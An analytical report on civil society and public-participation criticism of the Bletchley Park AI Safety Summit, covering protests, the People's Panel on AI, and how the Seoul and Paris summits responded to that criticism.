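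In February 2024, twenty technology companies, including Meta, partly answered the demand about elections by promising at the Munich Security Conference to combat deceptive AI content in that year's votes. The promise was voluntary, the kind of commitment the coalition had rejected.

On the summit's first day, Clara Maguire, executive director of The Citizens, said in the group's *PM Sunak Debases Himself, His Country with Desperate Musk Chat* (2023) that "today's risks" were not on Sunak's agenda. She overstated her case, because she herself mocked Michelle Donelan for observing that AI might affect disinformation, and ministers discussed election disinformation the next day. On the second day, the group aimed AI-generated adverts attacking Sunak at devices in and around Bletchley Park. Maguire said in the group's *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads* (2023) that she wanted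 delegates to know they too were targets of digitally altered imagery.

Some complaints about the guest list from the event's participants were also too sweeping. The actor and film director Alex Winter, another speaker, wrote in the Big Issue that the guests came mainly from technology companies and that the industry's expert critics had not been invited (Winter, in *AI's threat to democracy and labour looms large*). Companies and related bodies made up a third of the entries on the official list. Amba Kak, who was due to speak alongside him, spent both days at Bletchley Park and criticised the industry's power directly to its executives. Deborah Raji, also on the panel, signed the attendees' statement, as did Marietje Schaake, whom The Citizens quoted in the press release.

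### Children's rights at Queen Mary

On 2 November, Queen Mary University of London (2023) held an event on fair AI governance with the Alan Turing Institute, a parliamentary group on AI and the Big Innovation Centre, a think tank. Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights, said that AI summits had "literally pushed to the fringes" children's needs. She said AI already affected children through the allocation of benefits, the assumptions built into policing tools, and the use of their pictures to create abuse material. A week earlier, Connected by Data had noted a warning from the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes such material, that offenders were making thousands of AI images of real victims. The summit's programme did include a discussion called "AI for the next generation", but under the heading "AI for good".

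Other speakers worried about inequality between countries. Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, said that computing capacity, skills and infrastructure were concentrated in a few places. Angeline Wairegi of Strathmore University in Kenya warned that existing practices would entrench that inequality, and wanted everyone to have a say.

Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie Leads AI Fringe Event* (2023) describes the event as "aligned with" the government's summit, and both the Turing and UNESCO were on the official guest list, so this was not a protest. Unlike most of the week's other events, it also had a practical result. David Leslie, who led it, launched a programme of eight workbooks to update Britain's official guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector. The workbooks could help an official choose a system for assessing benefit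 claims, one of Kidron's examples, but guidance alone does not give a child or parent the right to challenge the result.

### Groups worried about extinction

While the Forum met in London, people who feared that AI could kill everyone gathered for an afternoon of talks at Wilton Hall, next to Bletchley Park. Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, and the AI safety company Conjecture organised the event, which had 260 places. Their *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* lists the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and the investor Jaan Tallinn among the speakers. It was their second such event. More than 250 people had attended the first, on 10 October at Conway Hall in London, where the programme included the Conservative MP Robert Buckland and questions from the audience, according to London Futurists.

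The organisers' complaint about participation was much like the open letter's. Otto, who announced the Wilton Hall talks on an online forum, wrote that society "unfortunately will not have a say" at the summit because only 150 people had invitations. But Conjecture was invited, and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, was attacking the summit as a participant. *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* (Stacey and Milmo, 2023) reported his fear that governments would agree to regulation that let companies keep developing "god-like" AI almost unchecked.

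PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems, planned protests in seven places in six countries on 21 October, including Parliament Square in London. Its supporters also protested outside Bletchley Park on 1 November. PauseAI (2023) praised Britain for acknowledging the risks and setting up an institute, but said that "good is not good enough". It wanted an immediate and indefinite pause, with legal limits and hardware restrictions that would apply before a company began to train a model. Matt Clifford had called a pause premature and did not expect "hard controls" from the summit.

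PauseAI argued that officials were relying on forecasts from before ChatGPT. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the predicted date of the first artificial general intelligence had moved from 2047 to 2026 in 18 months.

Like the unions, the protesters were kept out of the summit. *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* (Rowley, 2023) describes high metal fences, roadblocks and police on foot, bicycles and horses. One protester, Kabir Kumar, said he was not confident that his eight-year-old sister would live to be an adult. John Angus, a local man passing by, said the town had no work apart from nail bars and takeaways, and he reckoned AI would take over.

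Control AI, a campaign that started that October and whose backers included Leahy, opposed "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. The campaign thought these policies would let developers build more powerful systems without real limits. Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* claims credit for keeping any endorsement of the policies out of the summit's communiqué. This claim is hard to verify, and the government had not abandoned the idea, since one of its roundtables discussed how developers should scale responsibly.

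Control AI could also point to public opinion. In a poll it commissioned from YouGov, 60 per cent of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group. In the same update, the Campaign asked supporters to sign a petition for a worldwide moratorium. The petition had 48 signatures at the time. The two figures are compatible, since agreeing with a pollster takes less effort than finding and signing a petition, but the poll did not give these campaigns the kind of mandate a union gets from its members.

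Some of the critics' demands were directly opposed, so no summit could have satisfied them all. The equity group at the Forum wanted companies to open up their foundation models and governments to make computing power a basic utility. PauseAI wanted to restrict the hardware, and in September campaigners had protested at Meta's headquarters against the release of model weights, which lets anyone run a model and cannot be reversed. Winter called talk of doomsday a diversion from real problems, while PauseAI thought ministers were not nearly alarmed enough.

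Campaigners on both sides thought that companies had too much influence over the summit and that voluntary promises were inadequate, so criticism from both directions was not good evidence that ministers had found a sensible middle course. The Real Facebook Oversight Board called for a licensing authority, and PauseAI called for controls on training. Either policy would have given a public body the power to refuse a developer permission, a power that nobody at Bletchley Park agreed to create.

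By early 2026 some of these campaigners were marching together. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a protest that set off from OpenAI's London offices and stopped traffic near King's Cross. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, and other speakers along the route talked about the different effects AI could have.

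## The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data, one of the open letter's coordinators, organised the People's Panel on AI, a group of eleven people chosen by lot. The panel attended the AI Fringe in London from 31 October to 3 November 2023 and followed the Bletchley Park summit from a distance. At the end of the week, it made seven recommendations on how to govern AI.

A deliberative panel gives a small group, drawn by lot to reflect the population, time to hear evidence and debate it before making recommendations, whereas a poll records what people already think. Tim Davies, who led the project for Connected by Data, promised when he announced the closing event that the panel would "dig deeper than polling" (Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI*).

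### Recruitment and preparation

The Sortition Foundation, which runs such lotteries, contacted people who had joined a list of potential participants. More than 490 were interested, and the foundation drew 12 by stratified random sampling, a lottery that also balances the group by characteristics such as age and region. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* (Davies, 2023) describes an even gender split, ages from 22 to 70 and an ethnic mix close to the UK's. Some members could explain how AI works, and others had never thought about it. *Let's give people power over AI* (Tennison and Davies) lists carers, civil servants, retired engineers and tearoom owners among the members. One of the 12 fell ill, so 11 took part.

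Hopkins Van Mil, a firm that specialises in public dialogue, announced in *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) that it would run the discussions. The Mozilla Foundation was the main funder. Two Cambridge bodies also contributed: the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science and the Public, and the Accelerate Programme, which promotes the use of AI in research. The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation.

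The organisers had six weeks to design and run the panel. Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, had feared that this was too fast for proper deliberation. Afterwards she said at a Connected by Data event that the team had kept to all its principles, and that she was trying to use "lightning deliberation" in other work.

The panel was small and its task was broad by the usual standard for citizens' juries. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for assessing AI systems, describes a citizens' jury as 12 to 24 people who meet for two to seven days and work best on one clearly defined question. The People's Panel had to review a week of events, compare them with its members' hopes, imagine how the public might share in decisions about AI, and advise government, industry, academia and civil society.

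### The week in London

The members first met on Zoom, for two hours on 25 October. When the organisers asked for one word to describe their feelings about AI, the answers included "frightened", "nervous", "curious" and "potential". *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (Davies, 2023) covers the panel's first day in London, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (Davies, 2023) covers the second, and the fourth bulletin, from Connected by Data, covers the third.

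- **Tuesday 31 October:** Members travelled to London in the morning and discussed AI they already knew, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery apps. At the British Library they heard Nick Clegg of Meta, the journalist Madhumita Murgia and a panel that included Chloe Smith. An hour of reflection followed, with Abeba Birhane's help.
- **Wednesday 1 November:** They tried generative AI tools in the morning. They also talked one to one with scientists at the Kavli Centre's Hopes and Fears Lab and attended a Fringe session on the public's voice in AI. In the evening they worked in small groups on questions of their own.
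- **Thursday 2 November:** After the Fringe's sessions on work, they watched a recording of the summit's roundtable chairs reporting back. They then returned to the library to question four experts, including Jack Stilgoe and Katie Arthur, an official from the technology department. A Fringe panel on democracy followed, and members ended the day by describing a 2028 in which AI had gone well.
- **Friday 3 November:** They spent the morning on their recommendations and presented them at 1.30 pm at Friends House, near Euston station, and online.

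At Wednesday's session on the public's voice, the panel asked whether the discussion should start from "what is good for society" instead of from technology. That evening the members wrote alternative starting points, such as how people want to work and travel, and whether they need schools. The summit's organisers had started with what frontier models could do. A minister who started with the panel's questions might conclude that AI had little to offer on some of them.

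### The seven recommendations

Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, sets out what the members asked for:

1. a global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, and includes the Global South
2. a British system of AI governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making"
3. work to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities in classrooms, homes, workplaces and communities
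4. a safe transition to working alongside AI, with training, so that nobody is left behind
5. a continuing national conversation on AI, for which the panel itself should be kept on
6. inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs
7. transparency from everyone involved, at all times

The members did not say how the global body would choose its citizens or what it could compel a country or company to do. They were more specific about Britain, where roundtables of scientists, ethicists, civil society and industry would supply evidence and citizens would then work on decisions with the government. This would limit experts and companies mainly to giving evidence. At Bletchley Park they had taken part in the discussions, while the public could only send in questions beforehand.

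For the fourth recommendation, the panel suggested a "tax pot" for retraining, funded by employers. Britain had charged large employers an apprenticeship levy since 2017, so ministers had a model to adapt. The members left open whether every employer should pay or only those replacing staff with AI. Charging only those replacing staff is arguably fairer, but officials would have to work out which job losses AI had caused.

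The panel's example of transparency was the "black box flight recorder", which stores data that investigators read after a plane crash. The AI Fringe report describes the equivalent for AI as a tamper-proof record of private activity, which investigators and inquiries could open when the public interest required it. If a program wrongly stopped someone's benefits, for example, an investigator might be able to see what information it had used. Companies could keep their trade secrets the rest of the time. The panel did not settle what the record must contain, who would keep it or which failures would justify opening it.

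Members wanted binding law but did not explicitly ask for it in any of their seven recommendations. They asked why Britain was not following the European Union towards stronger rules, and one said, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" They also discussed what AI should not be used for, including abusing personal data, profiling that undermines equality and, according to Davies in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, replacing judges and jurors.

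### From fear to qualified hope

According to Tennison and Davies, fear was the main emotion at the start, and several members became more hopeful during the week. The organisers said people worried less once they had seen what AI could not do. On the Wednesday, the group had received an answer from ChatGPT naming Boris Johnson as prime minister as of its last update in January 2022. Members were surprised that it had no live information, and came to see it as a tool with faults. After meeting the scientists, some concluded that medical AI mainly saved time and could do little where data was missing.

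This hope depended partly on the weaknesses of 2023's models. Chatbots soon began searching the web for current information, so a panel repeating the exercise today would need other reasons to feel reassured. A more durable gain was that some members, according to a facilitator, left feeling better able to challenge AI that was not working in their interests.

One member was "still on the fence" after the second day, though with different hopes and concerns. Another had decided that AI was not going away and it was better to learn about it than ignore it. The published accounts give no before-and-after figures, so it is impossible to tell how many members changed their views, or by how much.

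The AI Fringe report says that the members did not agree on everything, but it does not list their disagreements. The unnamed quotations suggest that openness was one of them. One comment calls for "full disclosure" of things such as social media algorithms, while another seeks a balance between honesty with the public and a company's revenue. The flight recorder looks like a compromise between these positions. It is also in tension with the demand for transparency "at all times", since the record would stay closed until something went wrong.

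### What eleven people can represent

The panel could not measure public opinion. Each member was 9 per cent of the group, so one different name in the draw could have changed the balance on any question. All had volunteered for the lottery and could spare most of a working week. They came only from England but made recommendations for the whole UK. Long days together also risk groupthink, which the 2022 framework lists among the weaknesses of citizens' juries. One member, Janet, called the week exhausting and recalled people waking at 3 am to write down questions.

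The organisers acknowledged in their chapter of the Fringe's report that "no one group can speak for the entire public". Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who advised the project, argued that large surveys and deliberation serve different purposes, and that deliberation suits questions where people must weigh one aim against another. Tennison and Davies preferred many local discussions to a single panel that settled everything, because the right answer depends on how AI is used. For example, people might accept software that sends patrols to streets with many burglaries, but object if it leads to more stop and search in minority neighbourhoods.

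The members justified their role by comparing it with jury service, in which the state already trusts ordinary people with serious decisions. The comparison is good evidence that ordinary people are competent to do such work, but weaker evidence that the panel had authority. A jury answers a narrow question after hearing both sides, and its verdict is legally binding, whereas the panel had a very wide question and no power.

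Other designs come closer to a jury's conditions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes a hypothetical British assembly of 100 people who spend 60 hours on a single question, the risks of AI persuasion, after the government has promised a public reply. In a real example from Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents chosen by lot spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. County officials had taken up the question themselves, so the residents were advising people who could act on their answers.

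### Who shaped the discussion

The day before the panel's first session in London, Connected by Data helped release a letter attacking the summit. An organisation with a public position on an event is a poor choice to run an impartial review of it. Connected by Data does not discuss this conflict of interest in its bulletins. It did hand recruitment, facilitation and evaluation to others, although the Ada Lovelace Institute, which paid for the evaluation, also supported the panel and signed the attendees' statement.

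The panel's members were glad that the Bletchley Declaration had acknowledged the importance of AI safety. They wanted to hear more about current harms, especially through social media, but also about practical ways to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. The letter's signatories, by contrast, had treated the summit's concerns as remote.

The members' enthusiasm for public participation is more open to doubt. Public participation appears in the first, second and fifth recommendations, and Connected by Data campaigns for it. Tennison and Davies attributed the members' enthusiasm to their experience on the panel. But the organisers had also told them to think about how people might be involved in decisions, so they were almost certain to propose something of the kind. The bulletins also mix the members' views with the organisers'. Under the heading "Panel insights", for example,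 Davies criticised the government for holding few direct discussions with the public before the summit.

The Fringe also influenced the panel. Milltown Partners, which ran the Fringe, had a seat on the panel's advisory group, and panel members heard speakers from Meta and Adobe. They also heard critics of the industry, including Birhane, and on the Friday they complained that there had been too little about the power technologists hold. The gaps in the programme may have mattered more than the company speakers. The Fringe's morning on work dealt mostly with skills, and the panel's recommendation on work is about training and does not mention software that manages or dismisses staff. None of the speakers named in the bulletins came from an AI safety group, so members encountered the case for worrying about loss of control mainly through the summit's recordings and documents.

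### Who listened

People from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google responded at the Friday presentation. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, said that the debate had included plenty from technologists, business leaders, politicians and academics but not enough "from the people". One attendee singled out the recommendation on work as "specific and tangible". The panel had not asked anyone in the room to accept or reject a particular proposal, which made praise easy to give.

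None of the bulletins mentions a reply from ministers. Officials did have some contact with the panel's members. The technology department supplied one of Thursday's experts and contributed to a session with the panel at a conference in March 2024, listed as *Nothing About Us Without Us* (2024). That month, Connected by Data still listed getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously among its challenges. Three weeks after the summit, Davies (2023) had reported in *Resources for Effective & Inclusive Public Deliberation on Data & AI Governance* that decision-makers were often not convinced they should listen to the public at all.

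The government preferred written consultation. In City AM, a member of the House of Lords described asking the minister for AI how the public could take part. The minister cited a survey for the national AI strategy, which received more than 400 responses, and a consultation on the white paper, which drew responses from more than 400 individuals and organisations. Both had far more respondents than the panel's eleven members, but such exercises mostly attract people who already follow the subject.

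The panel did not get the permanent role it had asked for. Most members agreed to stay involved, and two of them, Janet and Sharif, opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December 2023. The group met monthly on Zoom, but Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* says the organisation had committed time to this only until the end of March 2024, and appeals for sponsors.

Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* describes a smaller, six-member panel that advised a research programme from 2024 to 2025. Its members had already taken part in public discussions of AI, and three share first names with the 2023 panellists. In November 2024 the panel commented on early designs by government officials working on digital services. This was closer to policy than the first panel had come, though most of the later panel's advice went to researchers.

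### Towards a standing assembly

Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* presents the panel as proof that such reviews are feasible and useful, and recommends them for future summits. The week showed that they are feasible, but their usefulness to governments remains unproven because no government has used the results. The hosts in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi do not appear to have adopted the model, although France held a public consultation before its summit. In July 2026, at the workshop described in *Citizens' Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), campaigners including Connected by Data were still planning a "citizens' track" for Geneva.

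The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a more ambitious proposal from 2026, for the UK government to set up a properly funded standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with members chosen by lot. The proposal came from a one-day meeting of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The university also cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60 per cent of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions on AI.

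A permanent assembly could build up knowledge and check whether ministers had acted on its advice, which a temporary panel cannot do. But members who stay for years become specialists and may become campaigners, losing the ordinary perspective for which they were chosen. Regularly replacing members by lot would reduce that problem but lose some expertise. Connected by Data had favoured short reviews tied to particular events over "ongoing 'assemblies'". It accepted that such reviews would give the public influence but probably not the power to decide, which is less than the panel's second recommendation asked for.

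In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) goes further and proposes that a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, consider how fast frontier AI should develop. This would apply the panel's method to the summit's original subject, which the open letter's signatories had wanted to move away from.

The British government's recent plans do not include an assembly. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. He wanted developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check their work, which is similar in aim to the flight recorder. The announcement gives citizens no role in those checks.

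## Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its programme covered bias and AI's effect on jobs, as critics of the Bletchley Park summit had wanted, but the published list of participants had far fewer civil society groups than the 2023 list and still no trade union.

A change of this kind may or may not be the critics' doing. Four questions help to judge their influence on Seoul and on each later summit:

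- Did a subject or a seat that the critics had asked for appear?
- Is there a record linking it to them, such as a minister's explanation?
- Did the host have other reasons for it?
- Did it affect what governments and companies agreed, or only the programme?

The lack of a record does not rule out influence, since officials seldom credit their critics. The last question matters because a host can easily add a session, whereas other governments have to agree to a commitment.

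### Format and themes

The organisers always billed Seoul as a "mini summit" before a full meeting in France, according to Reuters' *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024). On the first evening, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a video conference of leaders. South Korea's presidential office listed the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, the UN, the European Union and five companies among those invited but did not name any civil society group, according to Michigan Public's *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* (2024).

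Ministers met in person the next afternoon at a research institute in Seoul, joined by companies, academics and a few civil society groups. South Korea's foreign ministry held a day-long AI Global Forum in the same place, with mostly the same participants, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, an American think tank. The forum was a little more open than the summit, since its organisers planned to stream the afternoon's expert sessions on YouTube. One session covered digital rights in a "digitally inclusive society".

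The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to safety as the summit's stated priorities. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines inclusivity as "the equitable sharing of AI's opportunities and benefits". This definition does not address the earlier complaints of exclusion, because the open letter's signatories had asked for a say over the technology, and people can share in its benefits without having one.

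The programme did more to address civil society groups' complaint about the choice of subjects. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2024) lists environmental damage, labour market effects, mass-produced misinformation and bias as subjects for the second of the ministers' two sessions. The Bletchley Park summit had no session on work, and the Seoul session covered it alongside three other large subjects.

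### Why the hosts widened the agenda

South Korean officials explained the new themes without mentioning the critics of the 2023 summit. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security, said the hosts wanted a balanced discussion of AI's risks and its "positive aspects". Another official said inclusivity meant narrowing the AI gap between rich countries and the Global South (Son, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable*). Yoon told the other leaders that everyone should enjoy the benefits of AI "regardless of where they live and how much they earn".

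South Korea had also adopted much of this language before the open letter. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (Yoon, 2024), Yoon recalled the Digital Bill of Rights his government had announced in September 2023, the month before the letter. Its five principles were freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Yoon had called for new digital rules in speeches at the United Nations, in New York and in Paris, and he presented the summit as a step towards writing them.

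South Korea also had a commercial interest in the attention to energy. Its science ministry planned to use the ministers' meeting to present the country's low-power AI chips as a response to AI's demand for electricity, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. In their joint statement, the ministers then encouraged companies to use such chips.

On the British side, Michelle Donelan told a meeting of more than 50 business representatives on 14 May that the summit would widen its focus. She said she wanted the day's conversations to shape the government's approach. Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, spoke on the panel, so one of the groups behind the attendees' statement had a chance to put its case to officials. But Donelan had already announced the three themes in her opening remarks. techUK (2024), which hosted the meeting,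 records that its members also asked for discussion beyond the safety of advanced models, on matters such as the mutual recognition of standards.

The critics may have helped make a second summit devoted only to frontier AI look inadequate. But no published explanation by either host supports this, and South Korea had enough reasons of its own to widen the agenda. CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that the wider agenda diluted what had made Bletchley Park distinctive among the many international meetings on AI.

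### What leaders and ministers agreed

Ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government. They affirmed the importance of "active multi-stakeholder collaboration", including with civil society, and promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about governing AI. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contrasted this with the Bletchley Declaration and cited the open letter's complaint about exclusion.

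The promise is firmer than Bletchley Park's promise to involve partners "as appropriate", but the leaders did not say who the stakeholders were or what role they would have. They justified the promise by saying that AI would affect all states, so a host could claim to have kept it by inviting more governments. The declaration does not mention workers.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed on a longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It mentions employees once, in a passage on using AI in industry to raise productivity and "reduce the burden on employees while protecting rights and safety". Ministers also welcomed efforts to retrain the workforce as "confident users and developers of AI". A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software already uses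 AI in a sense, but retraining would not give that worker any power to challenge the software.

In the statement, ministers said that "vulnerable groups" should share in AI's benefits. They praised automated procedures in public services, including welfare, but did not mention the kind of system that had wrongly singled out benefit claimants in Britain and the Netherlands. They also encouraged developing countries to join discussions of AI governance, which was a gain for those governments.

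The programme included four harms that the critics had raised, but their inclusion had little effect on what governments agreed. In their text, the ministers treated only one of the four, environmental damage, as a problem to be reduced. They discussed work mainly as a matter of skills and productivity. Neither the leaders nor the ministers mentioned bias or misinformation, although the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration had named bias among the issues they had to address.

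Civil society's most definite role was helping to identify risk thresholds for frontier AI. Ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to determine when a model's risks would become severe, for example because it could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. AI safety groups were much better placed to do this work than unions.

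### The participants list

The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit: participants list* (2024) has 50 entries: 20 governments, 3 multilateral organisations, 18 companies and industry bodies, and 9 organisations from academia and civil society. The last group made up 18 per cent of the list, compared with 38 per cent at Bletchley Park. Sorted by the same categories, the nine are:

| Kind of organisation | Number | Organisations |
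|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2 | Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, Seoul National University |
| Research institutes, academies and think tanks | 4 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Carnegie Endowment, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Mila |
| Rights and advocacy bodies | 1 | Humane Intelligence |
| AI safety groups | 2 | Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute |
| Funders | 0 | None |

Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that organises public tests of AI models, is in the advocacy row only because it fits the other rows even less well. The list includes no unions and no organisations of patients, benefit claimants, consumers or disabled people. Of the seven organisations that had signed the attendees' statement at Bletchley Park, only the Ada Lovelace Institute appears.

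A smaller meeting was bound to have fewer guests of every kind, but its size does not explain why civil society's share fell so much. Companies kept their share, with 36 per cent of the entries compared with a third in 2023. Some absences were voluntary. Mozilla told Reuters that it was concentrating on the French summit.

The list is incomplete, as it omits eight governments that signed the ministerial statement, including those of Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications wrote that "many others from academia and civil society" took part in the summit. A group could therefore have attended without being listed, but The Guardian's *Seoul Summit Showcases UK's Progress on Making Advanced AI Safe* (2024) reported from the event that no South Korean civil society group was there.

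### Korean civil society's response

The day before the summit, six South Korean groups complained in the *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (Minbyun, 2024) that groups critical of the government's AI policies "were not even invited". They also said the summit's official web page did not properly explain how the meeting would work or who would take part. The signatories included the digital committee of Minbyun, a lawyers' association; Jinbonet, which campaigns for digital rights; and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a large watchdog organisation.

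The groups welcomed international discussion of AI's risks, including the Bletchley Park summit, and did not mention the London open letter. They objected to what the hosts meant by inclusion. Lee Jong-ho, the science minister, had spoken of sharing AI's benefits and respecting cultural and linguistic diversity. The groups replied that developing countries and marginalised people should be "actors in the governance of AI", not just beneficiaries or consumers. They wanted countries to negotiate rules in an open forum where all could participate equally, instead of "an elite club". In English they wrote that the organisers had "inadvertently" undermined inclusion, but in Korean they omitted that qualifier and accused the organisers of damaging it from the start.

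Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development* reports that 14 South Korean and international companies signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge on the second day of the summit. The pledge included services for "socially vulnerable groups". Such services may be useful, but the companies would decide what to offer, which is the approach civil society critics disliked.

The groups also complained about domestic law. The science ministry said it wanted to stop abuses such as deepfakes, but it defended leaving penalties out of its AI bill, saying too much regulation could hold back industry. The groups asked how the government could prevent abuse without enforceable safeguards, and called for binding rules at home and abroad.

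The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, its closing release, says that China's participants included civil society. On the published evidence, no civil society group attended from South Korea, the democracy hosting the summit.

None of the six signatories was a union, and they did not mention jobs. In June 2025, however, three of them joined a statement that also dealt with unemployment, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025). In January 2026 the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions was among the South Korean civil society organisations (2026) that demanded a voice for people affected by AI in the country's national action plan. This coalition was much closer to the one behind the London letter.

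### Verdicts from London

British groups were more pleased with the agenda than with the guest list. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute recalled the criticism that Bletchley Park had included too few unions and civil society groups, and said the problem had "not necessarily been remedied this time around". His own institute had a place in Seoul, so he was again asking for other groups to be included. He also said that civil society had little contact with the leaders of the new AI safety institutes and little presence on their boards.

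Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data thought the main improvement was that the discussion now covered more known harms. He cited £8.5 million in grants that the British government had announced at the summit for research on "systemic AI safety", the study of AI's effects on society as a whole. He hoped this research would include work, public services and the power of large companies.

Of the outcomes at Seoul, these grants are the most likely to have resulted from the 2023 criticism. The signatories of the attendees' statement had asked governments to stop treating safety as a matter for laboratories alone, and Bennett welcomed the grants as a sign that officials now agreed. The government also committed money, which it had not done for the other new themes. But neither she nor Cantwell-Corn claimed that their campaigns had led to the grants, and the programme was a British decision that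 bound no other country.

When the AI Fringe returned for a half-day event in June, Resham Kotecha of the Open Data Institute said that Bletchley Park had not done enough to include a wide range of voices, and that outside groups still had to bring people together themselves. She wanted public money for this work because small organisations had to compete with technology companies' much larger teams for politicians' attention. Funding also matters for taking part in summits, since an invitation to Seoul is of little use to a charity that cannot pay for the journey or spare anyone to prepare for it.

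### The companies' safety commitments

The summit's most concrete result came from industry. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, agreed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online collection of AI policies. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, in which it would:

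- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- commit not to develop or release a model if it could not do so

The companies' promises were voluntary, but they had named signatories, a deadline and a document that outsiders could check. The leaders' promise to include a wide range of stakeholders had no deadline or measure of success. This is partly because it is easier to tell whether a company has published a framework than whether a discussion is inclusive. But the hosts could have promised something equally easy to check, such as a set number of places for unions at the next summit.

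The companies mentioned civil society and the public in the last of their eight points. They agreed to explain "how, if at all," they involved such outsiders in assessing the risks of their models and the adequacy of their frameworks. A company could therefore meet this commitment by saying that it had involved none. Governments had a stronger position, because companies were to seek advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".

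The arrangement resembled what several critics, including the signatories of the attendees' statement, had opposed in 2023. Control AI had claimed credit for keeping any endorsement of responsible scaling policies out of the Bletchley communiqué, but six months later governments announced similar promises as an achievement.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited an April Politico report that three of four leading developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley Park. Asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the technology department called the new ones "a historic first". Davies said that under a voluntary system, companies "can simply decide to walk away". He wanted regulators to be able to keep a model off the market before governments negotiated with its developer,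 as they do with medicines.

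## Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part. The future of work was one of five official themes, and union leaders spoke about it. More than 70 employers promised to promote the involvement of workers' representatives in decisions about AI. This was much closer to what critics of the Bletchley Park summit had wanted than anything agreed in Seoul. But France also used the summit to attract investment, and researchers who feared a catastrophe complained that it had neglected the gravest risks.

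### Five themes

The summit's themes were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, ran the preparations, and each theme had its own envoy. "Public-interest AI" meant shared datasets, open software and training that would let governments, researchers and small organisations use AI without depending on a few large companies. Safety, which had been almost the whole subject of the 2023 summit, came under "trust in AI". The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the scope as broader than that of the previous two summits.

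A week of other events surrounded the summit. The French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists a scientific conference, a weekend on AI and culture that was open to the public, and a "Business Day" for companies and investors at Station F, a start-up centre.

### Civil society and union participants

More than 700 people joined the working groups that prepared the summit from mid-2024, and more than 500 organisations attended five meetings for civil society. The French Presidency gave these figures for each theme:

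| Theme | Who contributed |
|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | More than 200 people |
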